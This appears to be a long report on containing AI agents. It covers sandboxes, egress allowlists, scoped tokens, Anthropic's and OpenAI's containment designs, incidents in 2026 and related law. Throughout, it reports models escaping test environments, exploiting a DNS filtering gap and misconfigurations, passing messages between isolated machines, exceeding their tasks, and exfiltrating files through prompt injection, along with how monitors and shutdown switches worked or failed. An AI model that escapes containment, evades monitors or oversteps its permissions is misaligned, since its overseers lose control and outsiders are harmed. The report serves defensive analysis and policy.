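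Technical limits can stop attacks that the model's own defences miss. In a phishing exercise, Claude sent out credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Its defences rely heavily on what the user wants, and here the user, a tricked employee, had pasted in the instruction. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same script would also have sent them. Claude couldn't have sent the credentials if a sandbox had hidden the file, and an egress control would have blocked the outside address whatever Claude's reason for contacting it.

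After the exercise, staff shared the prompt on the company's chat system to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read that system. The team added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### What each limit makes impossible

The table assumes that each limit works as intended, which several did not in 2026.

| Limit | What it makes impossible | Powers it mainly restricts | What can still go wrong |
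|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox or virtual machine | Reaching files and programs outside it | Tools, provisioning | Damage to anything the owner shares with it |
| Egress control | Contacting addresses that aren't on the list | Web use, provisioning | Misuse of an address on the list |
| Read-only access | Changing or deleting the data | Tools | Leaks of what the agent reads |
| Credentials kept outside the sandbox | Copying a password or key | Tools, provisioning | Misuse of the account during the session |
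| Short-lived tokens | Using access after it expires | Tools, provisioning | Anything the agent does before then |
| Caps on spending, time and machines | Exceeding the total | Provisioning | Harm that costs little |
| Stop switch | Further actions by the model | All three | Effects of earlier actions, and programs still running |

The limits depend on one another. An agent with read-only access and an open internet connection can publish every file it reads. An agent in a well-built sandbox can rent a computer outside it if the agent has a cloud credential and can reach the cloud provider.

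If a credential is kept outside the sandbox, another program must hold it. To add an event to the user's calendar, for example, the agent sends a request to that program, which attaches the credential and forwards the request. An attacker who hijacks the agent can still add bogus events to the calendar but can't steal the credential and use it later.

Short-lived tokens reduce the same danger when the agent does need to hold a credential. A thief has at most an hour to use a one-hour token, compared with up to 90 days for a 90-day token. But a program that sends one request a second can still make 3,600 requests in an hour, so the token should also grant as few permissions as possible. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, each session gets its own token with reduced permissions. The user's credentials stay in the computer's password store, and cancelling the session's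 token doesn't lock the user out.

Read-only access is one of the easiest limits to impose, and Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent far more widely if the agent can only read a database. Cowork offers a middle setting for folders, in which the agent can read and write files but not delete them. This should prevent the most obvious accidents, though an agent with write access may still be able to overwrite a file with useless content.

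Caps are easy to get wrong because many budget tools only send a warning. If an agent rents twenty machines at $2 an hour each and the billing figures arrive eight hours late, it can overspend by $320 before anyone sees the first warning. A limit on the number of machines and how long each can run takes effect immediately. The forgotten machine described earlier, which cost its owner $17,500 a year, would have cost $8 if the cloud account had deleted it after four hours. A cap must also apply to the total, since an agent limited to £300 per payment can still spend £3,000 in ten payments.

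### An allowed address allows everything behind it

Anthropic's Cowork limited outbound traffic to an allowlist of addresses, which included Anthropic's own API because the product can't work without it. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in a user's folder could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic writes that the sandbox "worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The allowlist didn't block the upload because it went to an approved address.

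Allowing an agent to reach a web address also allows it to use every function there. The people who wrote the list of allowed addresses had thought of it as a set of safe destinations. A company may allow a code-sharing site so that its agent can download software, but the same site also lets people publish files. If a list contains ten sites with thirty functions each, the agent has 300 functions available, while the person who approved the list may have thought about ten. The same problem arose inside a company's network when OpenAI's agents turned a service for installing software into a message board.

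Anthropic's fix checks whose account a request uses as well as where it is going. A proxy, a program the traffic must pass through, now accepts only requests that carry the session's own token. It runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

The older isolation software worked, but the proxy that Anthropic had written itself failed. Anthropic concludes that the newest, custom-built part of a system is often the weakest. That seems true of its own products so far, although OpenAI's later tests found flaws in the older software too.

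Approval can also go out of date. Users can inspect a tool installed on their own computer and keep the same version, but the owner of a remote tool can change what it does at any time. Anthropic recommends testing unfamiliar remote tools on fake data first. This would catch a tool that is already malicious, but not one that becomes malicious later.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different kind of containment for each of its three main agent products, largely because their users differ.

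| Design | Protection | Convenience | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary container (code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat app) | The code never runs on the user's computer, and its files disappear after the session | No setup, but no lasting workspace or direct access to the user's files | A short wait for the container; Anthropic must protect its own servers and keep customers apart |
| Sandbox on the user's machine (Claude Code) | The agent can write only in the project folder, and has no network access by default | Works directly on the user's files, with 84% fewer approval prompts | Little delay, but the user must understand the commands that still need approval |
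| Sealed virtual machine (Claude Cowork) | The code sees only the folders that the user shares | The user doesn't have to judge commands | A whole virtual computer must start, and the company's security software can't see inside |

The temporary container is the safest option for the user's computer because the agent's code doesn't run on it. The container runs under gVisor, software that sits between the container and the server's operating system. Most of Anthropic's work before launch was ordinary server security, such as setting up the network and keeping one customer's code from reaching another's. The design also limits what the agent can do, so it suits someone who wants a chart from a spreadsheet better than a programmer who wants an agent to work on a large project all week.

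Claude Code began with approval prompts for writing files, running commands and using the network. After people started to approve them without much attention, Anthropic added a sandbox that uses features of the operating system. Inside it, the agent can work mostly without asking, which cut prompts by 84%. That figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented. Unusually, though, the change made the product both more convenient and more restricted.

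The default settings still let the agent read files outside the project. If the phishing exercise were repeated, only the network rule could stop the theft, unless someone had also hidden the credentials file. Commands can also bypass the sandbox, because a program outside it decides whether each one must run inside. A persuasive malicious prompt or a careless approval can lead that program to exempt a command.

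A sandbox also has to be in place before untrusted code runs. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws that let code from a project folder run before Claude Code had asked the user whether to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the project's settings.

Most Cowork users aren't programmers, and Anthropic doesn't expect them to judge whether commands are safe. Cowork's first version ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, so no program outside could grant an exception. This was stricter, but if the virtual machine failed to start, the agent couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside, but the code the agent executes still runs inside. It also moved out the tools installed on the user's computer, partly because some of them have to work with other programs on that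 computer. An administrator now has to decide whether to trust those tools, as with any other software.

The virtual machine also keeps out the company's security software, which can detect one running program but not what happens inside it. Administrators can collect logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't live monitoring. A company may therefore have to choose between an agent with less access and one its security team can monitor more closely.

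For most office workers, the sealed machine seems the best of the three because it doesn't require them to understand commands. Any files they share with the agent are still at risk, so someone who shares their entire documents folder gets much less protection than someone who shares only a folder of venue quotes.

### Separating the model from its code

Cowork's current design divides the agent into two parts. One sends text to the model, receives its tool calls and applies the rules. The other runs the code the model writes. If both ran in the same place, that code might be able to change the rules, read the credentials or edit the logs.

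Microsoft sells this separation as a cloud service. With dynamic sessions in Azure Container Apps, a developer's program can send model-written code to a sandbox with its own virtual-machine boundary and receive the result. The developer can keep the agent's instructions and credentials in the main program. This is a sensible default for agents that do calculations or process files, because the code usually needs only the data.

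A sandbox does little to limit tools that run outside it. If the main program can send email, the model can still use it to send the wrong email. Results from the sandbox also enter the model's input, so they can carry a prompt injection. For example, an agent that runs a program to summarise customer reviews will read whatever the reviewers wrote, however well the sandbox contains the program.

### What Anthropic changed after July 2026

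When its models broke into real systems through a misconfigured test, Anthropic found that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside companies' hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and paused riskier training tasks for several weeks.

By the end of August, Anthropic had built a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious, to monitor its tests live. If a model tries aggressively to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Previously, Anthropic had mostly monitored a sample of transcripts after the tests ended. Live blocking can stop a first attempt, but only if the classifier recognises it.

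Anthropic uses a modified version in training to avoid rewarding the model for evading the monitor. Such rewards might teach the model to hide its behaviour rather than stop it.

A search of recent internal tests found no case in which a model broke through the sandbox's boundary to reach outside resources. Models had used various misconfigurations, but none of these led to a break-in elsewhere. This suggests that checking the settings deserves at least as much effort as buying a stronger sandbox.

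Anthropic now asks outside testers to do several things before they run a hacking test:

- Block internet access by default, leave open only the connection to the model's API, and keep the API key outside the sandbox.
- Check this configuration before every test.
- Have the model look for ways out under close supervision, ideally inside another sandbox, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds.
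- Write the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains valid if somebody has left the connection open, while "You do not have internet access" becomes false.

The last rule takes no extra work and addresses a known cause of the July incidents. The rehearsal takes more work, and a tester who plans thousands of runs needs a long one because a short one would probably miss a rare escape.

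Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and retired some shared internal services. It had started much of this work in April and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic says the effort failed to cover tests, especially those run by other companies.

### OpenAI's first pause

Immediately after discovering the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters if the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the changes that followed, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models the company planned to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

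Because control of a shared service gave agents a way out in July, OpenAI redesigned its network so that an agent can't reach the internet just by taking over one task or supporting service. The company also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced always-active permissions.

New monitors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. In August, it aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing in the monitoring system. If the activity probably crossed a critical boundary, staff were expected to pause it unless they established within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

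In the July incident, OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face a week after it ended. An hour is faster, but an agent that acts every 15 seconds can take 240 actions in that time.

### The escape of 20 September

The new controls failed within five weeks of OpenAI's announcement. On 20 September, an agent in training was answering a research question using a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up the addresses of websites, and reached the public internet. The agent used the connection to send questions to a public chatbot.

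TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the monitoring system sent an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and nobody ended the run by hand until two and a half hours later. An agent taking one action every 15 seconds could take 600 more actions in that time.

A chatbot query is a mild result, especially compared with the attack on Hugging Face, but the failure is worrying because OpenAI had just strengthened its controls and was relying on them. In its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe enough to run, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and although monitoring detected this, detection didn't lead to a prompt stop.

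A fault in a shutdown mechanism is especially likely to go unnoticed because people seldom use the mechanism. Suppose that a network barrier and a shutdown mechanism each fail on 1% of the occasions when they are needed. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 occasions. But if the shutdown mechanism has in fact never worked, both fail whenever the barrier does, which is once in 100 occasions. Regular drills are the obvious way to find such faults.

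According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, its second pause in less than three months. It also abandoned the affected training run and planned a new one. Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

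### A stored copy of the web

OpenAI's most advanced models now train with a stored copy of the web instead of live internet access. This protects outsiders as well as the company. If an agent fills in a police tip form on a stored page, nobody receives the tip. Stored pages also don't change, so staff can search them for malicious instructions in advance, which they can't do with a live website.

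But the run that escaped on 20 September was already using a stored copy. The copy gives the agent something to read, but network controls still have to block its access to everything else. Complete isolation isn't feasible yet. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections.

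OpenAI tested the new barriers by telling its strongest models to get through them. The tests used hundreds of billions of tokens. Some agents escaped hardened virtual machines by combining several software flaws, and others passed messages between machines that were supposed to be isolated. Kitson reports that OpenAI then contributed security fixes to several widely used open-source projects, including gVisor, which Anthropic's temporary containers use. Even an isolation program with a good record may therefore contain flaws that a stronger model can find.

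Outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research also reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system on 22 October, the day before OpenAI announced that training had resumed. KSL did not say how serious they were.

OpenAI says its monitoring currently catches every attempt to get around its security. In a deliberate test, the company knows which agents are trying to escape and can check whether the monitor caught them. It doesn't know this in ordinary training, so a missed attempt might go unrecorded. According to Kitson, OpenAI expects that more powerful models might find weaknesses it doesn't know about.

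These barriers are for research, where conditions differ from those in products. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training. An agent that books rooms for a customer also needs the live web, so developers can't protect it by limiting it to a stored copy.

### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

OpenAI has since built a central system to stop research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026) explains the steps:

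1. A monitor sends Control Room the identification number of the job to stop.
2. The next time the job asks for output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking each one again. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay. In 35 seconds, an agent that acts every 15 seconds would take two or three more actions. At that rate, 1,200 agents, the number that shared messages in July, would take about 2,800 actions.

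Control Room is also designed to fail closed, so if it breaks down or someone tampers with it, jobs lose access to the model until Control Room works again. The shutdown on 20 September failed open instead, so the fault let the job carry on. Failing closed is safer, but it means a fault in one central system can stop all the research that depends on it. That is probably acceptable for training runs, but a hospital that used an agent to pass on urgent test results would need a backup.

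The 35 seconds begin only when a monitor or a person triggers the shutdown. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff decided that nobody needed to intervene, so a faster switch would have made no difference. OpenAI has since removed some of that discretion by making jobs stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

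Cutting off an agent's access to its model stops it from choosing new actions, but doesn't stop a script it has left on a rented machine. A stop switch for an agent that can create machines should therefore also delete those machines and cancel their credentials. This requires a list of the machines, which the agent shouldn't keep itself.

Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other jobs. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's customer-facing services run on a more centralised system, which already has ways to take a model offline.

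### Permissions for an agent that rents test machines

Suppose a company makes booking software for venues and wants an agent to test each new version on several kinds of computer. The agent has to start machines, install the software, try it and report any faults. The company could give it the password to its cloud account and tell it to be careful. These permissions would let it do the same job with far less access:

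| What the agent needs | What it may do | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Run five at once and start 20 a day, all of a type that costs $1 an hour | A small program that holds the cloud credential and starts machines on request |
| Time | Use each machine for up to four hours | The same program, which deletes the machine |
| Network | Reach a test copy of the booking system and a read-only store of software | A firewall outside the test machines |
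| Source code | Read it, and write reports to one separate folder | Permissions on the files |
| Data | Use invented customers and simulated payments | A separate cloud account with no real data in it |
| Access to the test system | Use a different token for each machine, valid for four hours | The test system |

The agent's own program runs on a separate computer, which can contact the model company but can't run the code under test. The firewall logs connections itself, because an agent with administrator rights on a test machine could turn off that machine's logging. If a machine tries to reach a forbidden address, a stop switch cuts off the model, cancels the tokens and deletes every machine on the provisioning program's list.

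The software store has to be read-only for the agents, or they could leave messages in it, as OpenAI's agents did. Separate tokens make it harder for an agent on one machine to act as another. The provisioning program should accept only a few fixed requests, such as "start a test machine of type B", with no option to change the time limit or the firewall. Because the company writes that program itself, it is the part that most needs outside review.

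With these limits, the agent can waste at most $80 a day on machines (20 × 4 × $1), or $240 over a long weekend. If it had the cloud password instead, it could start 200 machines on Friday evening and run up a bill of $14,400 in 72 hours, even without affecting the company's customers.

The agent can still do other damage. It might wreck the test system, which the company can rebuild from a copy. It might put a harmful program or a prompt injection in its report folder, so people should open the reports as plain text and other agents should treat them as untrusted. To work, the agent also has to send the source code it reads to the model company. Since that company's address is allowed, a proxy should check that each request to it uses the company's own account. A flaw in the virtual machines could also let the agent escape, as some of OpenAI's agents did in its tests.

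In the most likely costly failure, the agent stays within its limits but reports that a version of the software works when it doesn't. The company could then release software that books two weddings into the same hall. The agent's permissions can't prevent this because reporting results is its job. The company could have a separate program rerun the tests, or ask a person to try the most important features before each release.

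Any new permission would change this list. For instance, if the software uses a live map service, the agent may need to contact it, and a request could contain a piece of the source code. A proxy could reduce this risk by accepting only a venue's number from a fixed list and looking up the address itself. The agent could then test the map but send very little else.

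## What do laws, standards and company rules require?

A company that gave its testing agent the password to its cloud account, instead of the narrower permissions above, probably wouldn't break any law written for AI. Most binding rules apply to developers of the largest models and deal with disasters, such as an attack that kills dozens of people. Few limit what a business may let an agent do.

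An invented case helps show the gaps in these rules. An events company in Dublin runs an agent on an American developer's hosted model and asks it to watch for cancellations at a popular venue in Cork. The agent rents 40 small machines on the company's cloud account, at two cents an hour each or about $38 for the weekend, and each machine loads the venue's booking page every second. The site crashes for the weekend, and the venue loses €40,000 in bookings.

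| Rule | Who it binds | Main duty | Who enforces it | Status in December 2026 | Powers it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers | Assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | In force, with fines since 2 August 2026 | All three, as factors to assess |
| California's frontier AI law | Developers | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents | State attorney general | In force since January 2026 | None directly |
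| US testing framework | Developers | Give the government early access to new models | Nobody formally | Voluntary and unpublished | Unknown |
| White House directive | Developers | Report incidents and repair the harm | Unclear | Issued 9 October 2026 | All three, but only after an incident |
| EU AI Act, human oversight | Makers and users of high-risk systems | Have a competent person who can intervene | National regulators | Starts 2 December 2027 | Only in high-risk uses |
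| Singapore's framework for agents | Businesses that deploy agents | Limit access, choose points for human approval | Nobody | Voluntary | All three |
| US guidance on agent incidents | Mainly developers | Restrict access, networks and copying | Nobody | Voluntary | All three |
| US customer identity proposal | Cloud companies | Verify foreign customers | Commerce Department | Not in force | Provisioning |

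### Europe's duties for developers

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers must test these models, reduce large-scale risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign it must assess four risks, including loss of control, and must consider whether a model can use tools, work autonomously or replicate itself. Unsupervised web use, self-directed tool use and self-created computing environments therefore all count in the assessment, but developers remain free to offer them.

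Signatories must also decide who is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides this responsibility into overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and checking that the management works. Signatories must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. This could have helped OpenAI's on-call staff when they handled the June alert.

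The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The safety questions included whether models run in environments they can't escape (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests.

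Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of yearly sales, or up to €600 million for a company with sales of €20 billion.

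### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development on a model before its developer puts it on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, shows how the Act's definitions reinforce this exemption. The duties fall on providers, defined as those who place a model on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before that point. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, so on a plain reading, the company owed no duties under the Act for that model.

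There are several arguments against that reading. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models that a company uses only in-house. One of the Act's recitals (explanatory notes that guide courts) gives this some support. The recital excludes purely internal use only if that use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A model that helps to build the next commercial model might fail the first condition, and one that steals users' credentials might fail the second.

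The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines this as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, so an accident doesn't fit the definition well, even though it involved Hugging Face's real servers. A third argument, which Stanciuc attributes to people familiar with the Commission's plans, is that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

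OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the Act, according to Euractiv. That doesn't settle the dispute, because a company may report an incident as a precaution without accepting that it has to. The exemption is also weaker for models already on sale. Anthropic's incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial product, so it may matter whether each test took place before or after the model went on sale.

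The companies seem to have the better argument about the Act's wording, and the Commission about its purpose. Exempting unreleased models makes sense if they can't affect anyone outside the laboratory, but in July they did. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt how far the Commission's powers extend. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Bertuzzi, Euronews, 2026) calls these cases the first test of the Act's limits.

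The exemption wouldn't apply in the Cork case, because the developer sells the model. But the crash of one booking site is far too small to be a systemic risk, so the developer would probably have nothing to report.

### California's threshold

California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which means the risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, more than 20,000 times the venue's loss. The definition includes cyberattacks and thefts that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

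Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. Even the attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

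State law applies to some unreleased models. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Huxiu reports that an Illinois law expressly covers development, although its main disclosure duties begin when a company deploys a model.

### "Not optional"

Federal policy started from voluntary cooperation. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework under which the government could examine powerful models before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to prepare for classified testing and up to 30 days of government access. As of mid-October, the administration hadn't published the framework, and according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it was unclear which models the framework covers. Outsiders therefore can't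 tell whether the tests examine what a model does when it can rent computers.

Congress could make such tests mandatory. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists one bill that would require evaluations of certain models before deployment and a draft that would cover transparency and security testing.

On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA and the president of OpenAI signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. The companies should also ensure that their models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new legal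 requirements.

Ten days later, the White House took a harder line after Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. Its Super Intelligence Force responded that all AI companies must immediately report incidents involving their models and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, note that the statement didn't explain how the government would enforce this or punish a company that refused. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes it as a rare effort by this administration to exert more power over AI companies. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force was still getting started.

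Companies still have reason to comply. Andrew Ferguson, who co-chairs the task force, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has legal powers of its own. Axios reported in October that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, after sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so a company that promises customers its agents can't leave a sandbox may face FTC action if they can. The FTC therefore has some influence over containment without any law on AI agents, although it usually acts after the harm.

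### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

California's law and the EU Code both rely heavily on safety frameworks that developers write themselves. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang and Kodama, 2025) finds that rules in several places are converging on this approach and recommends that China require such frameworks too. Developers know their own models best, but they have a reason to keep their commitments vague, because California can fine them up to $1 million for breaking their own framework.

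OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that the company has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally. Loss of control includes conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers, which it calls exploratory:

- A model in the first tier completes complex tasks but works below the level of an expert, and deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations.
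- A model in the second tier has about as much impact as an expert and can reliably evade many kinds of monitoring.
- A model in the third tier outperforms the best experts, works alone for long periods, and can acquire resources even when people are trying to stop it.

An agent can do serious harm without the stealth that the second tier requires. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face openly wrote that they were exceeding their task.

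The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. This threshold matched provisioning almost exactly, but later versions replaced it with thresholds for models whose reasoning and stealth could undermine human control. OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it moved autonomous replication to its Preparedness Framework's list of areas for further research. These changes seem premature now that models have copied themselves across several machines in experiments.

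Anthropic's policy has changed too. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* notes that an early version treated even "low-level autonomous capabilities" as a sign of significantly higher risk. The February 2026 version focuses more on the opportunity for sabotage, which depends on a model's access to sensitive systems as well as its ability to act alone and deceive people. This is an improvement because it takes account of how much damage a model's access would let it do. But the policy is aimed mainly at very large harms. All three companies' thresholds leave customers to decide which cloud accounts to give an agent, and a model well below every threshold could have crashed the venue's website.

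### Businesses that deploy agents

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that a person can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. Businesses that use these systems must assign the job of supervising them to someone with the training and authority to do it. An amendment delayed the start of these requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

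The Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its purpose. An agent that shortlists job applicants is high-risk because its decisions affect people's careers, even if a recruiter approves every step. The Dublin company's agent isn't high-risk, even though it can rent computers unsupervised, because watching for cancellations isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, fits the Cork case much better. It advises businesses to limit an agent's tools and access before deployment, require human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions, and check that the people giving approval are still paying attention. A company that followed this advice would probably have capped the number of machines. The framework is voluntary, but businesses remain responsible under existing law for what their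 agents do.

The most specific American guidance is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which three federal agencies issued in October. It covers each of the three powers:

- For web use, it recommends a strict allowlist where possible, with all network traffic going through a monitored gateway.
- For tools, it recommends least privilege and clear instructions about what the task includes.
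- For provisioning, it recommends machines that are used once and then discarded, and restrictions on any route by which an agent could copy a model or run one unmonitored.

The agencies also tell developers to expect agents to often find and exploit misconfigurations. That is sensible, since most of the summer's incidents depended on a misconfiguration. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test powerful agents on long tasks, but the agencies say it may also suit businesses that deploy them.

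They define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break explicit or implicit limits. Renting the 40 machines would probably count, since the company clearly hadn't meant its agent to flood a website. Near misses are counted separately. An example would be the agent trying to rent 40 machines but being stopped at two by a quota. The definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection, because an attacker instructed them. If a law used this definition, the company might have to find out why its agent rented the machines before it knew whether to report the rental.

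In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, began work on standards for AI agents, including ways to identify them and control what they are authorised to do.

### Cloud companies and websites

A cloud company could have noticed the 40 machines before anyone else. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that used their machines to train large AI models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The proposal appears to have stalled without a final rule. Many cloud companies run some checks anyway to prevent fraud.

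An identity check would not have stopped the agent in Dublin. The events company is a real business with a valid payment card, and the agent has permission to use the company's account. The cloud company would verify the customer's identity, but the problem is that the customer doesn't know what its software is doing. The proposed reporting duty would not apply either, because the machines only load a web page.

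The check would still let the venue's lawyers find out afterwards who rented the machines. It would also hinder an agent that tries to open its own account, and it would raise the cost of starting each new copy in a self-funding population. An agent using a stolen account would pass the check just as the Dublin agent does, but the investigators would then find the wrong person.

To prevent the harm, a cloud company would have to check the action as well as the customer. If the number of machines suddenly increased, it could ask the account holder to confirm the change on a separate device that the agent can't reach. It could also offer agent accounts with low default limits. A spending alert would do little here because the machines cost only 80 cents an hour.

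Websites mostly set rules for agents and have few duties towards them. Many publish a file called robots.txt listing pages that programs should stay away from, but compliance is voluntary. Terms of use and laws against unauthorised access have more legal force. In March 2026, a US judge ordered Perplexity, an AI company, to keep its shopping agent out of customers' password-protected Amazon accounts, which it had been entering with the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court put the order on hold, so it remains unsettled whether a user's permission is enough to authorise an agent on somebody else's site.

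The Cork venue's website needed a way to tell that 40 visitors were the same customer. Permission wasn't the problem, because the venue had published its page for anyone to read.

### Identifiers and certificates

An agent identifier is a label that an agent attaches to its requests so that a website can tell which agent sent them and who is responsible for it. The label preferably includes a digital signature that others can check. Without an identifier, requests from 40 machines at 40 different addresses look to the venue like 40 visitors who each load a page once a second. If all the requests carried the same identifier, the venue could count 40 requests a second from a single source, block them and contact the company in Dublin.

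This would work only if the identifier also applied to the scripts that the agent leaves on its machines. A criminal would omit it. Websites could refuse programs without identifiers, but they would first have to tell programs from people, which is difficult when an agent uses an ordinary browser. Identifiers also let companies track a person's agent from site to site, so perhaps the identifier should name a company that can find the owner, rather than the owner. The best argument for identifiers is that most owners aren't criminals and would want to know that their agent was breaking something.

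*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes autonomy certificates, which an outside body would issue to tell other developers and agents how an agent behaves. Suppose the Dublin agent had a certificate for level 4, at which the user approves important actions. A cloud company might rent machines only to agents certified at that level or below, since their users would have to approve each request.

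The certificate would help if the company couldn't switch off the approval prompt. If the company did switch it off, the certificate would no longer describe the agent that was running. The levels also measure how much the user is involved, but not how much damage the agent can do. An unsupervised agent limited to two machines would get a worse rating than a supervised one with no such limit, even though the first couldn't have crashed the site. A certificate listing the agent's access and technical limits would be more useful to the venue.

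### Incident reports

A formal report of an incident to a government body can help other companies avoid the same failure, provided someone publishes the findings. Existing and proposed reporting schemes differ in how soon a report is due and what counts as an incident.

| Scheme | Deadline | Would the developer have to report the Cork crash? |
|---|---|---|
| California's law | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | No, because nobody was hurt |
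| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days after the developer becomes aware, depending on the harm | Probably not |
| White House directive | "Immediately" | Perhaps, since it sets no minimum level of harm |
| *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) | 24 hours after discovery | Only if the crash weakened a claim in the developer's safety argument |

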